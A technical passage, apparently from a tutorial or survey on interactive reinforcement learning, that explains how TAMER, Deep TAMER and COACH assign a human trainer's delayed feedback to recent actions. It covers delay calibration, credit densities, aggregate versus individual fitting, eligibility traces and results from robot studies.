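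μ = 580 − 209 = 371 ms

σ = √(224² − 209²) ≈ 81 ms

The estimate of τ depends heavily on event 6. Without that one slow press, τ drops to 96 ms and the mean to 516 ms. Deleting it would be a mistake because τ is meant to describe occasional slow presses. Planting more events is a better remedy. Maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed times most probable, also tends to be less sensitive to a single extreme value than cubing the distances.

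With the latency added back, the ten gaps run from 0.46 to 1.24 seconds. TAMER's usual range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds would include eight of them, and the Mountain Car range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds would include only six. With the Mountain Car setting, four of this trainer's ten presses would give the target action no credit.

Unmistakable events are easy to judge, so delays fitted to them are probably too short for ordinary training. To measure the difference, the builder can add subtler mistakes, perhaps clips from earlier sessions in which several people agree on when the agent went wrong. The builder can also add a few predictable events, such as the agent rolling slowly toward a wall, to see whether the trainer tends to press early. For these events, the builder should keep early presses instead of discarding them as false alarms.

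The delay may also change during training. Arakawa and colleagues expected it to depend on how well people concentrate, and Mathewson and Pilarski suggested that fatigue and practice could alter people's feedback, but neither team measured a change in delay. The builder can check for one by repeating the calibration during a long session. With ten presses in each calibration and the scatter in the example, the two averages would have to differ by about 200 ms for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With 50 presses in each, about 90 ms would be enough. It makes sense to compare τ and the number of misses as well, because a tired trainer may react as quickly as ever to most events but very late, or not at all, to a few.

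These results apply only to key presses. Takeovers and brain signals are different responses and need their own calibration. If making the agent err on purpose would be unsafe, as with a robot that works near people, the builder can calibrate on recorded video or try to infer the lag from the training data.

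## Dividing a signal among recent actions with a delay distribution

A builder who knows a trainer's delay distribution can calculate how likely each recent action is to be the one a signal was meant for. TAMER does this whenever the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone call the resulting probabilities credit, and the agent uses them as weights when it trains its feedback model.

### From delays to credit

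The calculation assumes that each signal has a single target action. Knox and Stone expected this assumption to be wrong sometimes, but thought the effect would be small because the agent spreads credit over several steps.

Let f be the probability density of the delay, a curve whose area between two times is the probability that the delay falls between them. If a step began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, its credit is that area:

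credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

For the step still under way, a is zero. The credits of all the steps add up to 1.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used steps of about 150 ms and a uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with a height of 2.5 so that its area is 1. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it covers delays of 0 to 0.15 seconds, where the density is zero. The step before it covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, of which only the last 0.10 falls inside the range, so it gets 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each.

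The split depends on when in a step the press came. If it came 50 ms in, the five latest steps would get 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. In TAMER's published pseudocode, the agent checks for feedback once per step and measures delays back from that check. With 150 ms steps, this makes delays look 75 ms longer on average. *Deep TAMER* avoids this by using the time the feedback arrived.

Knox and Stone illustrate the method with a different density, gamma(2.0, 0.28), which has a long tail like that of reaction times in psychology experiments. It peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56. About 16% of its area lies below 0.2 seconds, although they write that the densities they use are always zero there. Anyone using it therefore has to cut off the early part and rescale the rest, or shift the whole curve later. The table compares the two densities with the curve fitted to the invented trainer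 in the calibration example, including the 80 ms of system latency.

| Time before the signal | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | Gamma(2.0, 0.28) | Same gamma, cut off below 0.2 s | Calibrated trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0 | 0.101 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.250 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.118 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 | 0.154 | 0.183 | 0.356 |
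| 0.60 to 0.75 s | 0 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.265 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 s | 0 | 0.083 | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| Over 0.90 s | 0 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.126 |

The fitted curve puts 52% of the credit on steps more than 0.6 seconds old, while the uniform density puts none there. The gamma density covers those steps, but it spreads the credit so thinly that no step gets more than about a fifth.

The method also works for slow agents. Knox and colleagues used a uniform delay density from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds on the robot Nexi, whose steps lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. If the trainer presses a second into a step, the current action gets all the credit. If she presses half a second into it, the current and previous actions get half each. If she presses less than 0.2 seconds into it, the previous action gets all the credit, whereas naive matching would wrongly credit the current one.

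When some of the feedback is for an episode that has just ended, the agent should not rescale the new episode's share of the credit to 100%. For example, if a Mountain Car trainer presses a key 0.3 seconds after a new episode begins, only 25% of the credit goes to the new episode's steps.

### Two ways to train the feedback model

Credit shows how likely each action is to be the target of a feedback signal, but the agent still has to train its feedback model on one signal with several possible targets. TAMER and Deep TAMER do this differently.

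TAMER uses *aggregate fitting*. It takes the feedback model's prediction for each recent step, multiplies it by the step's credit and adds up the results. The error is the difference between the signal and this sum:

error = signal − (c₁ĥ₁ + c₂ĥ₂ + …)

where cᵢ is the credit for step i and ĥᵢ is the predicted judgment of that step. The agent then adjusts the model to shrink the error, changing it most for the steps with the most credit. When the trainer gives no signal, the agent makes no adjustment, because she may simply not be paying attention.

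Deep TAMER uses *individual fitting*. It compares the signal with each prediction separately and minimizes the weighted sum of the squared errors:

loss = c₁(signal − ĥ₁)² + c₂(signal − ĥ₂)² + …

To see the difference, suppose a car accelerates right for two steps and then left for two, and the trainer presses a key at the end of the fourth. With the uniform density, the two steps to the right together get 0.75 of the credit, and the first step to the left gets 0.25. For simplicity, suppose the feedback model holds only one value for each direction, and that these values are already correct, at +1 for right and −1 for left.

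Aggregate fitting predicts a signal of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the trainer was judging a step to the right, the signal is +1 and the error is 0.5. If she was judging the step to the left, the signal is −1 and the error is −1.5. The first case is three times as likely, so the adjustments cancel out on average and the model stays correct.

With individual fitting, a signal of +1 matches the prediction for right, so the agent doesn't change it. But the signal is 2 higher than the prediction for left, so the agent raises that prediction. Likewise, a signal of −1 matches the prediction for left, but the agent lowers the prediction for right. No adjustments offset these changes, so the two predictions move toward each other even though they were initially correct.

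*Deep TAMER* justifies the change by hypothesizing that individual fitting "more faithfully reflects the intuition" that feedback applies to individual actions. The example suggests the opposite, because individual fitting uses a signal as a label for every action in the window, even if the signal has only one target.

### Why aggregate fitting can recover the judgments

Under the one-target assumption, a signal equals the trainer's judgment of step 1 with probability c₁, her judgment of step 2 with probability c₂, and so on. Its average value is therefore

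c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …

where hᵢ is her true judgment of step i. This is the sum that aggregate fitting calculates, with true judgments in place of predictions. A model trained to minimize squared error settles on the average of what it has to predict, so the true judgments fit best, provided that the credits are right and the feedback is varied enough to rule out other solutions.

The maze agent that alternates between a good and a bad move is a hard test, because naive matching reversed the signs of its labels. With delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps at probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signals that arrived during good moves averaged −0.2 and those during bad moves +0.2. Write g and b for the model's values for the good and the bad move. A signal that arrives during a good move judges a good move with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.6. During a bad move the probabilities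 are the other way round. Aggregate fitting therefore has to satisfy

0.4g + 0.6b = −0.2

0.6g + 0.4b = +0.2

The only solution is g = 1 and b = −1, which are the trainer's true judgments.

Individual fitting gives each move a weighted average of the signals in its window. For the good move, that is

0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.04

and for the bad move it is −0.04. The signs are right again, but the gap between the moves is only 4% of its true size.

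That may still be enough. Knox and Stone point out that a feedback model only needs to rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer, not reproduce the trainer's judgments. But the ranking can be wrong when individual fitting shrinks some actions' values more than others. Suppose there is a third action that the trainer praises only 65% of the time, so its true average is 0.3. If the agent had learned about that action while repeating it for long stretches, its learned value would be close to 0.3, and the agent would prefer it to the good move, whose learned value is 0.04.

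The argument for aggregate fitting also assumes that the trainer is equally likely to comment on every recent action. People who react mostly to mistakes violate this assumption, because their signals are more likely to be about a bad step than the timing suggests. If the maze agent's trainer comments on bad moves three times as often as on good ones, aggregate fitting gives the good move 0.27 and the bad one −1.24. Both values are too low, but the good move still ranks higher and most of the gap between them remains.

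Some signals have more than one target, which is not always a problem. If the trainer's signal is the average of her judgments over a whole maneuver, it is still a weighted sum, and the builder only has to choose weights that cover the maneuver. But no fixed set of weights can describe her signal if she presses "bad" because of the maneuver's worst moment.

### What a wrong delay distribution does

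All of this depends on knowing the delays. Suppose the agent treats 0, 1 and 2 steps as equally likely, as DQN-TAMER did. Aggregate fitting then has to satisfy

⅔g + ⅓b = −0.2

⅓g + ⅔b = +0.2

which gives the good move −0.6 and the bad one +0.6. The signs have reversed again, and the wrong values are three times as large as with naive matching. Individual fitting gives the good move the −0.07 already worked out for DQN-TAMER's flat credit, so its signs are wrong too, but only slightly.

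When moves strictly alternate, the only feature of the delay distribution that affects the result is how much more likely a signal is to be about a move of the current kind than one of the other kind. The true difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but the flat assumption makes it ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Aggregate fitting divides the true difference by the assumed one, and individual fitting multiplies them. Both get the sign right if the assumed difference is negative, which means giving more than half the credit to the move one step back, so the builder does not need the exact probabilities. For example, credits of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would give the good move 0.5 with aggregate fitting and 0.08 with individual fitting.

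Dividing by the assumed difference can give badly wrong values when that difference is close to zero. Credits of 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17 are fairly close to the true 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but they make the difference 0.04. Aggregate fitting then gives the good move a value of −5, and individual fitting gives it −0.008. The −5 is at least recognizable as an error, because the trainer's keys send only +1 and −1. Predictions well outside the range of possible signals are a warning that the delay distribution is wrong or that there is too little data.

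Strict alternation is the worst case. The next table applies the same calculation to other patterns, assuming unlimited feedback and that half of all actions are good. Each entry is the value for a good action, and the correct value is 1. Bad actions get the same value with the opposite sign.

| Order of good and bad actions | Naive matching | Individual fitting, correct delays | Individual fitting, flat delays | Aggregate fitting, correct delays | Aggregate fitting, flat delays |
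|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly alternating | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Independent | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Runs of 2 steps | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Runs of 10 steps | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.02 |

When actions are independent, aggregate fitting recovers the full value even with a flat delay distribution, because the judgments of the other two steps in the window behave like random noise. With runs of 10 steps, every method works, and measuring the delay helps little. The delay distribution matters most when behavior changes about as fast as the trainer reacts. In that case, a wrong distribution harms aggregate fitting more than individual fitting.

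### The price of aggregate fitting

Aggregate fitting can only separate actions that occur in different combinations. Suppose a robot always turns left and then drives forward, and every signal splits the credit equally between the two actions. If the turn is good and the driving is bad, the signals average zero. Values of +1 and −1 fit this average, but so do 0 and 0, or −5 and +5. More feedback of the same kind won't help. The robot has to try other combinations, such as turning without driving forward.

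Knox and Stone found that their agents usually explored enough without any special mechanism, because a trainer can keep punishing an action until another one looks better. That works less well here because punishment for driving forward also lowers the value of the turn, so the robot may stop doing both.

Even when the combinations vary, aggregate fitting amplifies noise. In the maze example, signals average 0.4 higher during bad moves than during good ones. Individual fitting multiplies this difference by 0.2, giving a gap of 0.08 between the two values, and aggregate fitting divides it by 0.2, giving a gap of 2. If chance makes the difference 0.1 too large, individual fitting is off by 0.02 and aggregate fitting by 0.5. With only these two moves to compare, both methods are equally likely to rank them correctly, because both rely on the same difference.

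TAMER's small, repeated updates hide some of this instability, but they also slow learning. If the model starts at zero and corrects a tenth of each error (a step size of 0.1), its estimated gap between the two maze moves takes about 500 signals to reach 63% of the true size. With immediate feedback, it would take 20.

The same choice arises when companies protect people's privacy by releasing only a group's average response, such as the share of users who installed an app after seeing an advertisement. In *Learning from Aggregate responses*, Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared two ways to train a model on these averages. The first fits the model's average prediction for a group to the group's average response, and the second fits the prediction for each member to that average. They proved that, with squared errors, the second method is the same as the first plus a penalty on differences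 between the predictions within a group.

The result carries over to unequal credits. For any signal,

individual loss = aggregate loss + c₁(ĥ₁ − m)² + c₂(ĥ₂ − m)² + …

where the aggregate loss is the squared error of the summed prediction and m is that prediction. The extra terms are the penalty, and they are the reason individual fitting blurs neighboring actions together. In the maze, a model with the correct values of +1 and −1 has an average individual loss of 1.92. A model that predicts zero for everything has a loss of 1, so individual fitting prefers it to the truth.

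The penalty also makes the estimates less variable. For linear models, Javanmard and colleagues derived exact formulas for systematic error (bias) and random error (variance). According to these formulas, with ten examples per parameter and groups of four, aggregate fitting has no bias but 24 times the variance of individual fitting, and its total error is lower only if the signal-to-noise ratio is above about 1.1. These numbers don't apply directly to a trainer's feedback, because the proof assumes random, non-overlapping groups, while the steps before a key press tend to resemble each other and one signal's window overlaps the next.

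Individual fitting suits groups whose members are alike. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) derives a limit on its error that is lowest when the examples in each group have similar true labels. Runs of 10 steps nearly meet this condition, and in them the good action lost only 0.12 of its value to the penalty.

A builder can also compromise between aggregate and individual fitting. Javanmard and colleagues propose multiplying the penalty by a number ρ between 0 (aggregate fitting) and 1 (individual fitting), and choosing the ρ that gives the best predictions on held-out data. In the maze, with correct delays, a ρ of 0.1 would give the good move a value of 0.29, which is well short of 1 but seven times what individual fitting gives.

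Individual fitting is also more practical with the small batches of examples that neural networks usually learn from, because aggregate fitting requires every member of a group to be in the same batch, as *PriorBoost* (2024) notes. Deep TAMER could have used aggregate fitting without changing how it builds its batches, because it already adds all the steps in a signal's window to the batch whenever it draws that signal from memory.

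### Experiments with human trainers

Knox and Stone tested aggregate fitting in Mountain Car with 19 trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes apiece, and the first agent was practice. The researchers compared the results with those of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the task's own reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and another to do well over 20.

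On average, the human-trained agents beat the version tuned for 3 episodes throughout. They also beat the version tuned for 20 episodes for the first five episodes, after which it caught up. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

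These results show that people can train an agent that acts several times before they can react. But they don't show how much the credit calculation contributed, because the experiment had no group using naive matching. It may have contributed little, since each of the car's swings lasts many steps. If a swing takes three seconds and the mean delay is 0.4 seconds, naive matching would preserve 73% of the gap between good and bad actions.

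*Deep TAMER* reports a similar study with Atari Bowling. In this game, the player moves a character up or down, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls. Nine people each played two games and practiced giving feedback for 10 minutes, then trained an agent for 15 minutes. Each agent ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer. Nine people also trained agents with the original TAMER, and those agents did significantly worse.

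The game ran at about 20 steps per second, and the agent treated all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. Each signal's credit was therefore split over a window of 76 steps, about 1.3% per step. The trainers gave a signal roughly every 25 steps, so an average action fell into the windows of three signals. Credit spread this widely can't distinguish an action from its neighbors, but it can connect a good throw to the praise that follows once the pins have fallen, which may be enough for this game.

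The comparison with TAMER does not show which kind of fitting is better either, because Deep TAMER changed more than the fitting method. It replaced a linear feedback model with a neural network that had already learned to compress images of the game. It also stored every signal and learned from it repeatedly, whereas TAMER used each one once. Any of the changes could explain the higher scores.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of density matters. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* reports that Deep TAMER performed well with a uniform density from 0.28 to 4 seconds but far worse with gamma(2, 0.28). The likely reason is the wait while the ball rolls, since the gamma density gives only 0.6% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, compared with 54% for the uniform one. The two densities differ in both shape and length, so the result does not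 favor flat densities in general. A gamma density with a longer scale might have worked as well.

### Later versions of the method

Knox changed TAMER's training rule in his 2012 dissertation, and the team that trained Nexi used the new version. The agent labels each step with the sum of all the signals that might apply to it, each multiplied by the step's share of the credit for that signal. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same rule.

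The names are confusing. Knox called this version "delay-weighted aggregate reward" because it adds up the signals that apply to one step. The survey on intrinsic feedback uses "delay-weighted, individual reward" for aggregate fitting, which adds up the predictions for several steps. It is therefore safer to compare implementations by formula than by name.

Adding up signals lets a trainer express stronger approval by pressing a key several times. But the method treats uncertainty as weak feedback. If a step has a 10% chance of being the target of a +1 signal, its label from that signal is 0.1, as though the trainer had slightly approved of it. Individual fitting would keep the label at +1 and give it a weight of 0.1. Adding up signals also blurs neighboring actions together, much as individual fitting does, because each step's label includes parts of signals meant for its neighbors.

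The Nexi team still got useful results from it. Knox, the only trainer, taught the robot five behaviors, including approaching an object and turning away from it, by changing only the feedback he gave. The first behavior took 27 minutes of active training. The robot's long time steps left little ambiguity about which action he meant, so this was an easy case for any method of assigning credit.

Researchers still use the credit calculation. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied it to spoken feedback with a gamma density, multiplying each reward by the step's credit before updating the feedback model. CREW is a platform for research on human guidance. Its documentation page, *Algorithm Example*, presents Deep TAMER as a prominent method and credits each signal to a window of steps to allow for reaction time.

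*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement" because their agents maximize predicted feedback instead of the task's own reward. The survey on intrinsic feedback notes that Deep TAMER struggled in more complex 3D environments. A better delay distribution would not necessarily fix that, since wrong credit is not the only thing that limits these agents.

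## Spreading feedback backwards with eligibility traces

TAMER uses each feedback signal to train a feedback model. COACH has no such model and uses each signal to change the policy directly, with an eligibility trace setting how much of the change goes to each past action. The builder needs only the number of steps to shift the feedback back and the rate at which the trace fades, not a full delay distribution.

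### Changing the policy directly

A COACH agent's policy gives every action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. The probabilities depend on a set of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. For any action, calculus gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Policy-gradient learning moves θ in that direction after praise and in the opposite direction after criticism:

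θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Here f is the feedback, α is a small step size and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction, called the gradient.

Suppose an agent can only turn left or right, and one number θ sets the probability of turning left, P = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient is 1 − P for a left turn and −P for a right turn. If θ starts at zero, P is 50%. With α = 1, a "good" for a left turn moves θ to 0.5 and raises P to 62%.

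When P reaches 90%, the same praise moves θ by only 0.1 for a left turn, but by 0.9 in the other direction for a right turn. Left turns are nine times as common, so these two effects cancel out if the feedback is unrelated to the turn. This limits the harm from misdirected feedback, provided the agent picks its actions at random with these probabilities.

In ordinary policy-gradient learning, f is often the *advantage*, how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in that state. A second learned function, the critic, usually estimates it. MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the critic with the trainer because their virtual-dog experiment suggested that people judge improvement. If the trainer's signals equal the advantage, the basic update leads to a policy that no small change can improve. She can't know the advantage exactly without seeing the agent's probabilities,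 so she estimates it by watching the agent act. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore classifies COACH separately from TAMER, as guidance that acts on the gradient.

### How the trace works

The basic update changes the probability of one action. With a trace, the agent keeps a running sum of gradients, e, and makes two calculations at every step:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

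θ ← θ + α f e

The decay λ lies between 0 and 1. An action k steps old has a weight of λᵏ, so with λ = 0.5 the last four actions have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The agent does not have to store the actions, because the trace e contains their combined effect.

Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, attribute the idea of eligibility traces to Klopf's 1972 hypothesis that a neuron stays eligible to learn for a short time after it fires. Klopf proposed that eligibility rises to a peak before it falls. Researchers in the 1980s simplified this to a sudden jump followed by a decay, which is easier to compute. People may learn in a similar way. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) found that models with a trace explained people's choices in a multi-step task better than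 models without one, and that eligibility faded over about 10 seconds.

Klopf's curve better matches the timing of a trainer's feedback. She is almost never judging the action under way, most often one from about half a second ago, and occasionally an older one.

### Real-time COACH, line by line

MacGlashan and colleagues call the version of COACH for fast agents Real-time COACH. The builder chooses a delay of d steps, a step size and one or more values of λ, each with its own trace. All the traces start at zero. At every time step, the agent then does the following:

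1. It draws an action from the policy and carries it out.
2. It observes the new state and adds up any signals that have arrived. Several quick presses therefore count as one stronger signal. The trainer's choice of signal also selects a trace.
3. It multiplies every trace by its own λ and adds the gradient for the action it took d steps ago.
4. It multiplies the selected trace by the total feedback and the step size, and adds the result to θ.

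If no signal arrives, f is zero and the policy stays the same, but the traces keep updating. The *fixed shift* in the third line means that the newest action in the trace is always d steps old, so an action cannot receive credit until d steps have passed.

On the TurtleBot, d was 6, or 0.198 seconds. Ordinary signals of +1 and −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, and a stronger signal of +4 used one with λ = 0.9999. These two values look similar, but they cover very different lengths of time. The weights in a long-running trace add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is a convenient measure of its reach. With steps of 33 ms,

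λ = 0.95: 20 steps × 33 ms = 0.66 seconds

λ = 0.9999: 10,000 steps × 33 ms = 330 seconds, or 5.5 minutes

An action at the end of this reach still has a bit over a third of its original weight. The same λ covers a different length of time when the steps are longer or shorter. A trace with λ = 0.95 reaches back 16 seconds in a grid world with steps of 800 ms, but only a tenth of a second on the prosthetic arm with steps of 5 ms. Keeping a reach of 0.66 seconds on that arm would require a λ of about 0.992.

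Unlike TAMER's credits, a trace's weights don't add up to 1, so raising λ makes each feedback signal stronger as well as spreading it further back. Raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the total weight by five. A builder who compares values of λ without adjusting the step size is changing both the strength of the feedback and its spread.

### Why a trace needs a shift

A trace without a shift gives the most credit to the newest action. With λ = 0.95 on the TurtleBot, 26% of the credit would go to actions from the last 0.2 seconds, which are too recent for anyone to have reacted to. The table shows how three traces divide credit among the same intervals as before, alongside the delays of the invented trainer from the calibration example.

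| Time before the signal | λ = 0.95, no shift | λ = 0.95, shift of 6 steps | λ = 0.85, shift of 14 steps | Calibrated trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0.208 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.130 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.493 | 0.356 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 s | 0.082 | 0.111 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 s | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
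| Over 0.90 s | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.116 | 0.126 |

The settings in the fourth column come from the calibration. If the bell-shaped part of Hockley's model is narrow, the delay is nearly a fixed wait of μ followed by an exponential tail with mean τ, and a shifted trace has the same shape. The shift should therefore be μ plus the system latency, here 371 + 80 = 451 ms or about 14 steps, and λ should be e^(−step length ÷ τ), here e^(−33/209) ≈ 0.85. The trace matches the model closely beyond 0.60 seconds. Because it starts abruptly, it gives no credit between 0.30 and 0.45 seconds, where 12% of this trainer's delays fall, and too much between 0.45 and 0.60 seconds. Shortening the shift by a few steps would reduce both errors.

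Few builders choose the shift this way. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say that the most common way to handle delay is to use a set number of past steps, and that people usually find this number in practice.

**Alternating actions.** A trace cannot make up for a missing shift when good and bad actions alternate. With the delays from the maze example, signals that arrive during good moves average −0.2 and those that arrive during bad moves average +0.2. A good move gets the signal that arrives during it at full weight, the next one at weight λ, and so on:

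−0.2 + 0.2λ − 0.2λ² + … = −0.2/(1 + λ)

The sign is wrong for every λ. Even the longest trace only halves the size of the push, to −0.1. With a shift of one step, the sum starts with the next signal instead:

0.2 − 0.2λ + 0.2λ² − … = +0.2/(1 + λ)

The good move now gets a positive push, whatever the decay.

This calculation assumes that the agent always alternates. If it sometimes tries the other move at random, as the policy-gradient formula requires, those rare moves get large updates that offset the error. Late feedback credited to a newer action then adds noise but no bias, for the reason given in the left-and-right example. Many practical systems give up this protection. On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that changes an action's score directly instead of following the gradient of its probability, because it responds faster to feedback. In that variant, misplaced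 praise raises the score of whichever action receives it, and nothing cancels the increase.

A trace much longer than the trainer's delay also slows learning, because it adds noise from unrelated actions. Suppose the delays are the same as before, but good and bad actions occur at random and equally often, and signals are far apart. An agent with λ = 0.5 then needs about a quarter as many signals to tell a good action from a bad one as an agent with neither a trace nor a shift. With λ = 0.95, it needs just as many as that agent, because the noise cancels the benefit of the trace. An agent with only a one-step shift needs about a sixth as many.

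In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, an earlier study with the Nao robot, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) used an actor-critic method whose policy trace was too short for human feedback. The trace had a decay of 0.3 and updates came about every 30 ms, so an action's weight fell below a thousandth after six steps, before anyone could have judged it. They tried to make up for the delay by stretching each key press over the steps that followed it, but this spreads the feedback to even later actions. It also hardly stretched the signal, because their formula kept only 1% of the reward from one step to the next.

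The robot did worst when its only reward came from the person. Mathewson and Pilarski blame noisy feedback and possible errors in this calculation. The timing probably contributed, but the study had only one participant, and he had to control the robot while judging it. The critic could also have passed some credit back to earlier actions.

Adding a fixed shift to a method with a critic can make the critic's estimates diverge. Critics usually learn from the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between what the critic predicted and the reward plus its next prediction. Daley and colleagues applied each error to the state visited one step earlier, in a task with two states and no rewards. The correct values were zero, but the estimates grew without limit from almost any starting point. This happens because the critic learns from its own predictions, which COACH does not do. To combine a critic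 with delayed human feedback, a builder can keep recent steps in memory, attach each signal to the right step, and only then calculate the error.

### Praising a whole sequence

The TurtleBot's short trace allowed for uncertainty about the trainer's reaction time, so its length should be similar to the spread of her delays. The long trace let her deliberately praise a whole sequence of actions. Its length didn't depend on her reaction time, so she needed a separate button for it.

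After one minute of driving, a single +4 from that button carried more than 300 times the total weight of a +1, mostly because its trace covered many more steps. An action from two minutes earlier still had 70% of its original weight, and the published algorithm never clears its traces. A press meant to praise one maneuver therefore reinforced nearly everything the robot had done since training began, including mistakes. Clearing the long trace at the start of a demonstration would limit the praise to that demonstration.

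*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows why, in theory, long traces need not make an agent learn the wrong thing. An advantage is measured against the agent's own average, so the advantages of future actions average zero no matter what the agent does now. When a trace carries these later signals back to an earlier action, they cancel out on average, leaving only the judgment of that action.

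But the argument depends on the trainer giving advantage feedback. If she praises every good action equally, her feedback does not average to zero, and a long trace credits each action with the praise that follows it. The agent then learns to collect future praise, like the agents that circled the maze instead of reaching the goal.

Shah and colleagues also argue that COACH can settle on the wrong policy if the feedback is a plain reward or a right-or-wrong label, because COACH ignores the task's discount factor. In their example, going left is worth about 14 in the long run and going right about 10. COACH would go left even when the agent discounts future rewards so heavily that going right is better.

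Their alternative, E-COACH, gives all past actions equal weight in the trace and multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, but it has no shift, and the proofs assume that feedback arrives on time. The factor γᵗ would also be a problem on a fast robot. With γ = 0.95 and steps of 33 ms, feedback given three seconds into an episode would be scaled to less than 1% of its original size.

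A simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues gives some direct evidence for traces. An agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid without entering the cells along the direct route. It received +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. COACH did poorly with λ = 0, since the reward at the goal changed only the last move. With λ = 0.9 it learned a reasonable route, though more slowly than Q-learning. A program gave the feedback immediately, and only the result of the earlier moves came late. The experiment therefore supports using a trace to reward a sequence of moves but gives little evidence about reaction time, although MacGlashan and colleagues say it helps justify traces as a remedy for delayed feedback.

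### The TurtleBot study

MacGlashan and colleagues trained the TurtleBot to perform five behaviors. At each step, the robot chose whether to drive forward, drive backward, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4, and could pause the training.

| Behavior | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far and back away when it is near | Learned | Learned |
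| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, the trainer took less than two minutes to teach and check each behavior. TAMER learned only the three behaviors taught in a single stage. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught the same for the cylinder. With both objects in view, the COACH robot went back and forth between them.

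TAMER's two failures have different causes. Learning to navigate to the cylinder relied on the long trace, because the trainer led the robot there with the ball and rewarded the whole trip at once. Most of the trip fell outside TAMER's credit window, so this was a failure of credit assignment, although a TAMER agent with a longer window for the +4 button might have done better.

In "alternate", TAMER learned about the cylinder but forgot some of what it had learned about the ball. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting in a simpler case. They taught a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the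 feedback model predicted, so the prediction for staying still fell below the prediction for driving forward, a problem that better timing would not have fixed. In COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

Their grid simulation, which had no feedback delay, also shows how much it matters what the feedback is taken to mean. Both methods correctly credited each signal to the latest action. When the program gave advantage feedback, COACH learned fastest, and 29% of TAMER runs never reached the goal in 100 episodes. When the program labeled actions as right or wrong instead, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

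The robot study shows that a shift and a trace can work on a machine that acts 30 times a second. It doesn't show that they assign credit better than TAMER's method, because the trainer was a co-author who knew how each algorithm would respond, the results are descriptions rather than scores, and the study included no version of COACH without a shift or a trace.

### Deep COACH

In COACH's robot experiment, the policy was a simple function of hand-designed image features. Arumugam and colleagues wanted a neural network to learn from raw images in Minecraft with very little feedback. Their version, Deep COACH, replaces the single running trace with stored pieces of experience.

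The agent records its steps in a *window*, pairing each signal with the action taken one step before it arrived. When the trainer gives a signal, the agent stores at most the last 10 steps of the window and starts a new one. To learn, it draws 16 stored windows at random, calculates a trace for each from scratch, multiplies each trace by the signal that ended its window, and averages the results. The agent can therefore learn from the same signal many times, which helps when a trainer gives fewer than a hundred signals.

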